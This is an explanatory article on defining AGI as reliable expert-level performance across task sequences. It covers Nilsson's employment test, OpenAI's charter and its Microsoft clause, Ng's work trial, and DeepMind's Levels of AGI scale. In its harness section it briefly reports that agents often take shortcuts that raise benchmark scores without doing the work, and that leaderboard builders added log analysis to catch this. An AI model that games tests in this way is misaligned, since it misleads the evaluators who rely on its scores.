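# Expert-level performance across sequences of tasks as a criterion for artificial general intelligence

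## What the threshold claims and how its terms are used

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system that is competent at a wide range of tasks. A program that can only play chess is not an AGI, even if it plays better than any human. People disagree about how wide the range has to be and how well the system has to perform across it. Under one popular criterion, a system counts as AGI when it reliably matches or exceeds human experts over varied sequences of tasks. Expert-level means at least as good as people with training and practice in the task. A task sequence is a series of tasks that the same system does one after another, where later tasks may depend on earlier ones.

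The proposal concerns only what a system can do, so applying it doesn't require knowing how the system works inside or whether it is conscious. That is a large part of its appeal. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) states the case for such definitions fairly before criticising them. The case is that if a system does expert-level work across a wide range of paid mental labour, asking for further proof of generality seems to raise a metaphysical question where a practical one has been settled. The criticism is that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and the party making the claim chooses the set.

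The proposal requires both breadth and skill, which are separate qualities. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word), which were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president whom Musser interviewed, thinks generality is enough, so he dates AGI to those early models. Someone who requires expert-level work would say those models had the breadth but lacked the skill.

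The term "artificial general intelligence" dates back to at least 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future weapons. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that the researcher Shane Legg suggested it around 2002, when Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book on broadly capable AI. They learned of Gubrud's paper only later. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says the term caught on among people who felt that projects like the chess machine Deep Blue had pulled the field away from its original goal.

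### The vocabulary of testing

An AI model is a program built around a very large set of numbers. Its developers adjust these numbers by training the model on data until it turns inputs such as questions into useful outputs such as answers. An agent is a model that acts, for example by opening files, running code and choosing its next step based on the results. Companies that sell agents describe them differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's phrase, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", alongside a definition from Anthropic based on the model directing its own process and use of tools. Tests of long sequences of work are mostly tests of agents, since a model that can only answer questions cannot carry out tasks such as filing a tax return.

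A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Calling a score "expert-level" also requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance or working time of people on the same tasks. A benchmark is saturated when systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates a good system from a better one. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding of the International AI Safety Report that many benchmarks have become saturated in recent years. A saturated benchmark is weak evidence of AGI, because it shows that systems have mastered those particular tasks and that testers need harder ones.

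The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test, and it can change the result substantially. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles with the testers' standard harness, and the same model scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. A score therefore describes a model and a harness together, and a fair comparison of two models either uses the same harness for both or gives each its best one. Lassiter and Bent describe the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which takes the first approach by running agents through one shared harness on nine benchmarks. Its builders also added automated analysis of the agents' logs, because agents often find shortcuts that raise the score without doing the work.

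### Three tasks alone and three tasks in a row

An assistant in a small accounting office might have three jobs for one client: preparing a tax return, writing a letter to explain it, and correcting the office's spreadsheet of the client's figures. A tester could examine each job separately. For the letter, the tester would provide a correct return. For the spreadsheet, the tester would provide one with a known error and accurate records to check it against. Mistakes in the assistant's own return would then not affect its work on the letter or the spreadsheet.

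When the assistant does the jobs in a row, it works from its own output. Suppose it enters a $4,000 expense twice on the return. The letter then explains a refund the client is not owed, and the spreadsheet correction changes the office's records to match the wrong return. The letter and the correction are both competent given that return, but the client still ends up with three wrong documents. Even if no mistake carries over, an assistant that succeeds nine times in ten at each job, with unrelated errors, gets all three right only about 73% of the time.

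The dependence between tasks can also help. A good accountant correcting the spreadsheet would notice that the expense appears there once but twice on the return, and would then fix the return and rewrite the letter. An assistant tested on each task separately never has the chance to do this. Separate scores can therefore overstate or understate how well a system would do on the whole sequence, and the only way to find out which is to run it.

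Over a long run, the assistant also has to remember earlier details. If the client mentioned at the start that she moved house in March, the assistant must still use that fact when it addresses the letter. Lassiter and Bent call this ability to stay consistent across memory, context and intent temporal coherence. An article on the Chinese site Huxiu, *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), describes the gap between doing parts of a project and completing the whole, using the real example of a website that lets visitors walk through the ancient Library of Alexandria. Building it took programming, historical research, interaction design, storytelling and organizing a lot of material. The writer thinks earlier models could do any one of these but could not combine them into a finished product. This is one observer's impression of one demonstration, so it can illustrate the gap but not measure it.

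### The choices any version must make

Aguilera Briones finds that "better than a human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three things unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. The expert version leaves more open, because anyone applying it must decide who the expert is, which tasks count, how long the run is, how often the system must succeed, how to combine the scores, and what tools and help to allow.

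An expert is a higher bar than some other definitions of AGI use. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares systems with a well-educated adult. Genewein and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, use the median human on most cognitive tasks. They remark that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, so a system that barely qualifies as AGI under an expert-level definition could be well past AGI under theirs. "Expert" is also vague, since it could mean a typical accountant, the best in the country or a whole firm. Experts also improve as their tools do. An accountant with an AI assistant is harder to match than the same accountant without one, so a threshold that doesn't specify a year will rise over time. Genewein and colleagues avoid this in their definition of superintelligence, which is much more detailed than most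 definitions of AGI, by comparing the system with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

The threshold also depends on which tasks count. Early visions of general machine intelligence included physical work. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. Machines continued to struggle with physical objects, and Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions then narrowed to cognitive tasks, and later to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Those tasks still vary in how they can be checked. Correcting a spreadsheet is a verifiable task, because a computer can check in seconds whether the result adds up. Writing a tactful and clear letter is a judgment task, because only a competent reader can tell whether it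 succeeds. Verifiable tasks cost less to test, so a tester on a budget will tend to pick too many of them. Exams built for people are also cheap to use, but Mitchell warns that a machine with a good score may lack the abilities that the same score would indicate in a person. Aguilera Briones adds that the tester should fix the range of tasks before seeing how the system performs, or else test it under conditions for which nobody prepared it. Otherwise a claimant can widen or narrow the range until the results support the claim.

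The length of the task sequence matters because a year of work makes different demands on an expert than an afternoon does. The three jobs in the accounting office might take an afternoon. Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* defines a "t-AGI" as a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts who are given time t. The expert's time is the natural measure of length, since a machine may finish in minutes what takes a person days.

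A threshold that requires a system to perform "reliably" must specify a success rate, because reliability is the share of attempts that succeed, not whether the system can ever succeed. Huxiu reports that raising the required rate from 50% to 80% cuts the length of work GPT-6 Astra can handle on its own from 12 hours to 70 minutes. An office would not keep an accountant who got half the returns wrong. But human experts also make mistakes, so requiring perfection would hold the system to a higher standard than the people it is supposed to match. The fair comparison is with the experts' own failure rate on the same work, which testers know only if the human baseline records failures as well as finished jobs.

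Whether a system passes can depend on how its scores are combined. Suppose a system scores 95 in four fields and 20 in a fifth, and the pass mark is 80. It passes if the rule uses the average, which is 80, or requires a pass in most fields. It fails if its worst score must reach the mark. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averages because a high score in one area can hide a complete lack of ability in another. In *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), a system reaches a given level only by reaching a threshold in every family of tasks, and its score in each family is its worst result there. When the bar is expert performance, strict rules of this kind demand something no person has ever done, since a system would have to match the tax accountant on tax, the surgeon on surgery and the translator on translation. Goertzel makes the related point that no real intelligence is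 totally general, because each is better at some problems than others.

The remaining question is which tools and help the system may use. A working accountant uses tax software, looks up rules and phones a colleague, so it would be odd to forbid the system all of these. It would be just as odd to credit the system alone if a person quietly corrected the return halfway through or picked the best of twenty attempts. Aguilera Briones also raises the question of initiative. A definition can require a system to set its own goals or accept work done on instruction, and a judge can apply either rule as long as the definition states which one it uses.

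### Why people want a line at all

Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". People keep trying to draw a line there anyway, partly because a forecast needs an event to put a date on. The wording of the event matters a great deal. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys in which the median date for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, while full automation of labour did not reach even odds until 2116. The two events sound nearly alike, and the answers are 69 years apart. (The surveys predate the advances of 2026, so the dates themselves are stale.)

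Safety rules need a threshold for a different reason, and it may have to be a different threshold. A rule that triggers precautions should take effect early, and Aguilera Briones notes that it can tolerate false alarms that would be unacceptable in a standard for announcing AGI's arrival. Some government strategies already refer to AGI, and Mitchell points out that the choice of definition could change how those policies apply. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that no regulation could fit all the definitions at once. Public claims can also leave the term undefined. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of AGI's arrival after the release of GPT-6 Astra, but AGI Society found that neither gave a definition or a test.

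A contract can make commercial rights depend on whether AGI has been achieved. For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer, provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the companies' attempts to make that provision workable. OpenAI's charter defined AGI in one sentence, which Willison considers too loose for an agreement with such high stakes. According to press reports, a 2023 version of the deal defined AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and that OpenAI would continue sharing revenue until the panel did so,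 but did not publish the test the panel would use. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause is no longer in effect.

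## Nilsson's employment test and OpenAI's charter definition

Under OpenAI's charter, the term AGI refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2005, before OpenAI existed, Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, also proposed measuring machine intelligence by work. In an *AI Magazine* article called *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, he suggested replacing the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge who chats with it by text can't tell it from a human. He wanted to test instead whether a machine could hold down a job.

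### The employment test

Nilsson's employment test requires AI programs to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and it measures progress by the fraction they can do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces the passage and his 22 example jobs, which he took from America's Job Bank, a US job-listing service. They include dishwasher, roofer's helper, paralegal, computer programmer, geographer, and marriage and family counselor. Nilsson (2008), in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, puts the full list at more than 1,500 jobs. He expected some colleagues to complain that nobody would ever automate all of them. He replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?", since humans do all of these jobs.

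The people who compiled the existing list were not trying to make an AI system look good, so using it partly answers Aguilera Briones's complaint that claimants choose their own tasks. But the list doesn't include weights for the jobs. If every title counts once, geographers matter as much as retail salespeople, who are far more numerous. The pass mark is also imprecise. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes the summary of Nilsson's article, where he wrote of automating "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay", but in the test itself he wrote of the jobs people do, with no "most". Within each job, the system only has to perform acceptably. That is a low bar for a dishwasher, but for a paralegal it is roughly the work of a trained practitioner, so the employment test comes close to requiring expert-level performance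 in skilled jobs.

*What is AGI?*, published by MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, cites a later passage in which Nilsson asks only that machines be able to automate the jobs, whether or not employers actually hand them over. One of his reasons is that many current jobs will disappear anyway, as the manufacture of buggy whips did. This seems right. Couples may prefer a human counselor even if a program gives equally good advice, and their preference is no evidence against the program. But the revised test is harder to run, because finding out which jobs machines could take requires a trial for each one, while the jobs they have already taken can be counted. MIRI suggests using a fixed list of economically important jobs with a vocational exam for each, like the written and driving exams for a US commercial driver's license.

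Nilsson wanted a single educable system to take the test, rather than a special-purpose program for each job. It would have limited built-in abilities but could learn any of the thousands of jobs humans do. Nilsson (2010) traces this preference to the 1990s, when he called for "habile" systems that would learn to use specialized software as people learn to use tools. In 1996 he posed the challenge of building a robot to run errands in an ordinary office building. The robot would have to do, or learn to do, anything people could reasonably expect of a machine with its sensors and limbs, and stay on the job for a year without returning to the factory for reprogramming. He reasoned that its builders could not foresee everything the occupants would ask for, so the robot would have to work some of it out for itself. A year of such errands is a much longer sequence of tasks than any vocational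 exam.

### From doing the jobs to being general

*Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes Nilsson's view as the pragmatic approach, on which we should accept that an AI has general human-level intelligence once it has made humans obsolete in most of the practical things they do. This approach is attractive because outsiders can observe job performance. For example, a law firm can find out within weeks whether the contracts a system drafts hold up, even if philosophers never agree on whether the system understands contract law.

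Paid work is also too varied to be done with a single trick. AI researchers have repeatedly treated one task as a sign of general intelligence, then seen a machine do it without being general. MIRI recalls that Allen Newell and his co-authors wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Chess programs went on to beat the best humans but could do nothing else. Driving happens in the messy physical world, but Google's driverless car relied on detailed maps of almost every road in the country, which Google had made beforehand and which wouldn't help with a job like proofreading. A system that can do hundreds of different jobs probably isn't relying on any one shortcut of this kind.

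Jobs also matter to people more directly than puzzle scores do. A government preparing for advanced AI needs to know whether paralegals and home health aides will still have work. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) quotes Nilsson while warning of what he calls the Turing Trap, in which machines that imitate people replace workers and leave them with little bargaining power. If he is right, job automation is worth measuring but is a bad goal.

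Nilsson claimed that human-level AI would imply that machines could do most paid tasks. The employment test, however, depends on the converse, that a machine's ability to do most paid tasks implies human-level AI. The converse doesn't follow, and Nilsson's own advice suggests that special-purpose systems might also be able to do most paid tasks. He urged researchers not to pursue automation by building such systems, and there would be less need for that advice if they could never succeed.

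### A bundle of specialists

Engineers could write 1,500 programs, one for each job in America's Job Bank, and add a switchboard that sends each request to the right program. The combined system would score 100% on the employment test. If a new job appeared, such as inspecting delivery drones, a human trainee might learn it in a few weeks, but the system couldn't do it at all until the engineers wrote another program. The perfect score would therefore reflect the engineers' effort and general intelligence, rather than any general intelligence in the system.

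MIRI describes a more modest version, a "Kludge AI" that combines many of the best narrow programs. It would be terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few, but MIRI points out that this is roughly true of any particular human. The Kludge AI may, however, lack the ability to solve unfamiliar problems and apply what it learns in one field to another. *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence* (2021) similarly objects that success on tests based on common human tasks, such as making coffee, would show intelligence but not necessarily general intelligence. Nilsson was aware of the problem. In his 2008 slides, he lists abilities that researchers had programmed separately, including game playing, theorem proving and expert judgment, and asks, without answering, whether some combination would add up to human-level AI.

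A defender of the test can reply that nobody will write 1,500 separate programs, so in practice only a general system would pass. That reply was strong when each specialized program took a human team years to build, but it is weaker for a developer who can afford practice material for every occupation on a published list. A defender can also say that the difference doesn't matter to a paralegal, who loses her job whether a bundle or a general system replaces her. That is true, but it supports the test only as a measure of economic impact. As the drone inspector's job shows, a bundle and a general system with the same score today can have very different prospects next year.

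The obvious repair is to include work that nobody prepared the system for. Adams and colleagues require that new tasks "do not require re-programming of the agent". The system may change its own structure as it learns, but its programmers may not modify it. IBM's Watson, which beat two *Jeopardy!* champions in 2011, would have failed this requirement. Adams and colleagues say that moving it to insurance or call-center work would have taken substantial reprogramming, which they compare to brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task. This rule makes the employment test much harder for a bundle to pass and much closer to what Nilsson wanted. Some researchers go further and argue that skill at known tasks is never a measure of intelligence, which is the view behind the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3.

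### Why a job is more than its tasks

Nilsson counted jobs, but tasks are easier to test, and the two counts can differ widely. If ten jobs each consist of ten equal tasks, a system that can do nine tasks in every job can do 90% of the tasks but none of the jobs in full. The newsletter Sendfull, in *Technology can automate tasks, not jobs*, compares a 2013 estimate that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation with the OECD's estimate of 9% three years later. It attributes the difference to the unit of analysis: the earlier study treated each occupation as a whole, while the OECD broke occupations into tasks.

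Some of what a worker does isn't on any list of tasks, so a system could do well on a separate exam for each duty and still be bad at the job. A lodging manager, for example, takes bookings, schedules staff and handles complaints. If a pipe bursts at night in a full hotel, the manager also has to decide which of these comes first, whom to wake and how much to spend.

Vocational exams only partly solve this. Mila Staneva, writing for the OECD, makes a good case for licensing exams, because exam writers choose questions by studying which tasks are most important and frequent in the occupation, and the pass mark gives a minimum standard where no data on human candidates exist. But Ernest Davis, also writing for the OECD, warns that these exams are designed to distinguish between human candidates. An examiner can safely leave out anything that every human candidate can already do. For example,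 a commercial driving exam has no section on recognizing that a child may follow a ball into the road, but a machine might well need one. Benchmarks that sample tasks from occupations, such as GDPval, face a similar difficulty.

Counting whole jobs also has a problem, because jobs change. A contributor to the forum discussion *What would a plausible capabilities timeline look like* observes that AI tends to take over part of a job cheaply, after which firms reorganize the rest. If a hotel chain gives bookings and schedules to software and has one manager cover four hotels, there is no good way to say how many jobs the software can do. A whole job is still the better unit for judging general competence, since it includes the decisions that connect the tasks, but it is much more expensive to test.

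### The charter's wording

The definition in OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, differs from Nilsson's test in almost every term. His test has no counterpart to the words "highly autonomous". On a strict reading, the system would set its own goals. But OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* gives people the long-term role of "deciding what is worth doing", so the strict reading would exclude the kind of system that OpenAI expects people to work with. On a looser reading, a person sets the goal and the system does the rest. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposes a test that fits this reading, in which an AI gets $100,000 and has a few months to make $1 million on a retail website. A human would still approve certain steps, open the bank account and sign contracts. The charter's definition doesn't specify how many such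 approvals a "highly autonomous" system may need.

The charter's definition uses the plural "systems", so read literally, it would include a collection of specialists, provided each was autonomous enough. Nilsson's test uses a plural too, "programs", but he also called for a single educable system. The charter's definition doesn't mention learning, so the bundle objection fully applies to it.

"Outperform humans" is a higher standard than doing a job acceptably, but it doesn't specify which humans or at what cost. AI Impacts (2014), a research group, points out that an early human-level system might cost far more to run than a person, so it could do better work than a paralegal and still not replace any paralegals. If a system must outperform humans at each skill separately, AI Impacts expects it to be far above human level at many skills by the time it reaches human level at the last one.

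The phrase "most economically valuable work" could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages. In a hypothetical economy with 60 shop and care workers who earn $30,000 each and 40 office professionals who earn $100,000 each, a system that outperforms only the professionals covers 40% of the workers and 69% of the wages. It would be AGI if work is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by number of workers. The definition excludes unpaid work, such as raising one's own children. It includes paid physical work, such as roofing and dishwashing, though people often read it as if it didn't. Fortune (2025) paraphrased it as doing most economically valuable "cognitive tasks" as well as or better than a human, which leaves out physical work and also lets a system qualify by matching humans instead of outperforming them.

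The value of work also changes as machines take it over. If software translates documents for almost nothing, translation makes up a smaller share of the economy, and work that still needs people makes up a larger one. José Hernández-Orallo, writing for the OECD, describes workers moving into new tasks, such as setting targets for AI systems and monitoring them. A system could thus outperform humans at most of the work of 2018 but still be unable to do most of the work of its own day, and the charter doesn't specify a reference year. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses another definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work or specify how to check whether a system qualifies.

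### The definition in the Microsoft agreement

The vagueness mattered most in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, because Microsoft's rights depended on whether AGI had arrived. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, only OpenAI's board could declare AGI. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring it, and Fortune reported that Microsoft worried it would do so prematurely.

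The reported profit test of 2023 was much easier to check than the charter's definition, but it was a worse test of general intelligence. One very popular narrow product could earn $100 billion, and a highly capable general system could earn nothing if its owner gave it away or a competitor matched it. Profit also doesn't measure how much of the work the machines did.

The board's power and the profit figure come from press reports, while the companies announced the later changes themselves. With the expert panel of October 2025, OpenAI lost the ability to confirm on its own that it had reached AGI. TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* quotes the announcement, which has the panel verify a declaration that OpenAI has already made. On that wording, the panel could reject a claim of AGI but could not open an inquiry of its own.

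The verdict also had fewer consequences now. Fortune reported that Microsoft would keep access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any models that reached AGI. Verification would still have ended the revenue payments and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Glenn Lockwood's summary of the terms says those rights would otherwise last until 2030.

In a joint statement on February 27, 2026, quoted by Willison, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. They dropped the AGI trigger two months later. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, the revenue payments stay at the same percentage, up to a total cap, and Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Both the payments and the license now run to fixed dates, so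 a declaration of AGI would change neither. Before adopting fixed dates, the companies had tried to determine AGI by a board's judgment, reportedly by a profit figure, and by a panel of experts.

### Ng's multi-day work trial

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) says he thinks AGI has become a term of hype. He says businesses that expect to reach it within a few quarters usually set a much lower bar than the public has in mind, which misleads students choosing what to study and executives deciding what to fund. He proposes the Turing-AGI Test, a work trial that lasts several days and is designed by a judge. The candidate, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom. For example, the judge might train the candidate as a call-center operator and then have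 it take calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

The training period is the best feature of the design because the candidate has to learn, from instruction, a job that the judge reveals only when the trial begins. A bundle of specialized systems could pass an exam in any job its builders anticipated. Learning a new job this way is close to what Nilsson meant by an educable system. Keeping the job secret also addresses the problem that developers tune their models to published benchmarks, at least indirectly. Ng keeps the judge's freedom from the original Turing test but drops the deception. He notes that when the Loebner Prize competition ran that test, programs had to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges.

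The trial covers only work that a person could do remotely, which excludes most of the manual jobs in Nilsson's test, such as dishwashing and roofing. It is also unclear how much experience the skilled human has. If the AI has two days of training and the human has ten years in call centers, the trial tests for expert-level performance. If both have only the same two days of training, it compares how fast they learn, and a win for the AI would be little evidence of expert-level performance.

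Ng doesn't specify how many trials a system must pass, and passing one is weak evidence of breadth. A system that can learn only 80% of remote jobs well enough to pass would still have an 80% chance of passing a trial on a randomly chosen job. Judges would need to run 14 such trials to bring its chance of passing them all below 5%. At several days each, the trials would take around two months if run one after another.

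## The Levels of AGI scale

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed a graded scale, whereas Ng's trial ends in a pass or a fail. The team, all at Google DeepMind, modeled the scale on the standard levels of driving automation because those levels gave regulators and carmakers a shared way to discuss partly self-driving cars. The scale rates a system's performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and its generality, which is the range of tasks it does that well.

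| Level | Performance standard | Narrow example (2023) | General example (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, IBM's Watson | none yet |
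| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | DALL-E 2, an image generator | none yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue; AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | none yet |

A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, that means all adults who are literate and fluent in English. "Expert" therefore means different things for different tasks. The top tenth of people who can write English includes many who have never been paid to write. But hardly anyone except radiologists can read a chest scan, so even the 50th percentile there requires a specialist's training. A system that matched the median radiologist would be expert-level in the ordinary sense but only Competent on the scale.

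The scale calls for comparing a system with people who have the relevant skill, but Morris and colleagues don't always do this. They rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because its images are better than most people could draw, even though most people aren't skilled at drawing.

A system is general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Its level is the standard it meets on most of them, so a Competent AGI must do at least as well as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks but can do worse at the rest. In September 2023, "Levels of AGI" rated ChatGPT and its rivals Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics, which made them Emerging AGI overall.

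### The reasons behind the design

"Levels of AGI" reviews nine earlier definitions, including the Turing test, OpenAI's charter and Suleyman's million-dollar challenge, and draws six principles from them. The first is to judge a system by what it can do rather than how it does it, partly because scientists have no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious. The second is that AGI needs both generality and performance.

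The third principle makes physical skill optional but treats "metacognitive" skills, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help, as prerequisites for generality. The argument for requiring learning is that no developer can prepare a system for every possible use. This requirement would exclude the bundle of 1,500 job programs, which couldn't learn to inspect drones. Not requiring physical skill also avoids a problem with the charter's definition. *AGI Defined*, a summary on the education site DeepLearning.AI, notes that the charter's wording would have described the internal combustion engine in the early 1900s, when farming made up most of the world's work.

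Under the fourth principle, a system qualifies if it has been shown to do the tasks, even if no one deploys it. Nilsson took the same view of jobs. The fifth principle is to use tasks that people value in real life, even if they are harder to score than a multiple-choice exam. The sixth is to define stages of progress instead of a single endpoint, so that several definitions fit on one scale. "Levels of AGI" treats Competent AGI as the best match for most earlier definitions of AGI and places the charter's definition two levels higher, at level 4. People who use different definitions can therefore agree on what a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

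### Autonomy as a separate scale

OpenAI's charter makes autonomy part of the definition of AGI. Morris and colleagues give it a separate scale, which describes how people use a system. At level 0, a person works without AI. At levels 1 to 3, the AI serves first as a tool, then as a consultant, and then as an equal collaborator. At level 4, which Morris and colleagues confusingly also call "Expert", the AI leads and a human gives guidance. At level 5, the AI is a fully autonomous agent.

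Greater capability makes higher autonomy possible but doesn't require it. A hospital could, for safety, use an Expert-level system only as a consultant. "Levels of AGI" predicted that full autonomy would probably require a general system at level 4 or 5, since such an agent has to act as people want without constant supervision and know when to consult them. Aguilera Briones rates the scale highly for separating capability from autonomy, because a judge who applies it knows exactly how autonomy affects the verdict.

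### What nobody has filled in

Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks, and *AGI Defined* adds that they don't give a method for choosing them. They ask for a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding new tasks. They also hesitate to set the share of tasks that a system must pass. They write that passing the majority would be enough for practical purposes, but a few lines later they say the share will probably be very high but below 100%, which is a much stricter standard than a bare majority. They also ask whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be required at certain levels, although their description of a general system already includes learning.

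Most benchmarks lack the human data needed to assign percentiles, too. To find out whether a system is at the 90th percentile of tax accountants, a tester would have to give the same returns to a large sample of accountants, under the same conditions and with the same software. Aguilera Briones also objects that the scale has no set procedure for revising its levels or choosing benchmarks, which leaves those decisions linked to the company that wrote the scale and builds some of the systems it would rate. The only visible revision so far is a harmless one from 2025, which renamed the Virtuoso level "Exceptional".

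*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) is a later attempt by some of the same researchers to supply the measurements. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and learning. Burnell and colleagues propose testing AI systems on private, independently checked tasks for each faculty, then giving a large sample of people the same tasks and tools. Each system would receive ten percentiles instead of one score. The sample would represent adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education, so the 90th percentile would be easier to reach than on the original scale, which compares systems only with people who have the relevant skill. Some of the tests don't exist yet, and Burnell and colleagues find large gaps for attention, metacognition, social cognition and learning, even though the original scale singles out learning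 as essential.

### Two systems and ten tasks

A judge who has a list of tasks and a percentile for each still has to combine the scores into one level. In an example with invented scores, testers compare two systems, Peak and Steady, with skilled adults on ten tasks.

| Task | Peak's percentile | Steady's percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a contract | 96 | 81 |
| Writing software | 97 | 78 |
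| Diagnosing illness from case notes | 93 | 75 |
| Preparing a tax return | 92 | 77 |
| Researching case law | 94 | 79 |
| Summarizing scientific papers | 95 | 82 |
| Proving theorems | 98 | 73 |
| Editing prose | 91 | 80 |
| Running a month-long project | 8 | 71 |
| Learning an unfamiliar job | 6 | 74 |
| **Mean** | **77** | **77** |
| **Minimum** | **6** | **71** |
| **Tasks at the 90th percentile or above** | **8** | **0** |

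Steady and Peak have the same mean score. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, would put Steady ahead by 77 to 56. Ranking by minimum score puts Steady far ahead, because it is Competent at every task, while Peak is worse than nearly every skilled adult at two. If "most tasks" means more than half, Peak ranks higher, because it is an Expert AGI and Steady is only a Competent one.

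Peak's win, however, depends on how the scale is interpreted and how the tasks are listed. If "most" means nine tasks in ten, Peak falls short even of Competent, since it reaches the median on only eight. If learning is compulsory, Peak isn't general at all. A tester could also reasonably split project management and learning into five tasks each. Peak, with the same abilities, would then be at Expert level on 8 tasks out of 18, which is no longer most of them.

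Using the minimum score avoids some of these problems but has its own. Adding a task can lower the minimum but never raise it, so extra tasks never make the exam easier to pass, and one badly designed test can cause a good system to fail. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* applies the minimum within each family of tasks and also requires performance to hold up when testers vary the tests, which makes a lucky pass less likely and the standard even stricter.

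In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) give a real example of a "jagged" system, one that performs unevenly across tasks. They express each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the human average, z = (x − μ)/σ, where x is the model's score, μ the human mean and σ the human standard deviation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on a mathematics contest where people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so its z-score was 1.99, roughly the top 3%. On ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles, it scored 41% where people averaged 64.2%, for a z-score of −1.02, roughly the bottom 16%. The mean of its two z-scores was 0.49, which is above the human average even though it did well below average on the visual puzzles.

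The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47, which raised the mean to 1.38. The gap between its two results also narrowed, so the "jaggedness index", the standard deviation of a model's z-scores, fell from 1.50 to 0.91. Two tasks are far too few to rate a model, and the figures are meant only to illustrate the method. The two scores also use different comparison groups, experts for the contest and people in general for the puzzles. Still, reporting the spread next to the mean is an improvement, because it would have distinguished Peak from Steady.

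The same paper describes an AGI level as the "floor" of a system's general capability. Taken literally, this is the minimum rule, which conflicts with the "most tasks" rule of 2023. But the paper also allows for "valleys of lower performance", so "floor" may not be literal.

### Could any human reach the Expert level?

No single person is an expert at most tasks, so the Expert level seems to require more generality than any human has. If a person had ten unrelated skills and a one-in-ten chance of being in the top tenth for each, the probability of being in the top tenth for six or more would be about 1 in 6,800. Real abilities tend to go together, which improves the odds, but the odds fall sharply because almost nobody has trained in ten professions.

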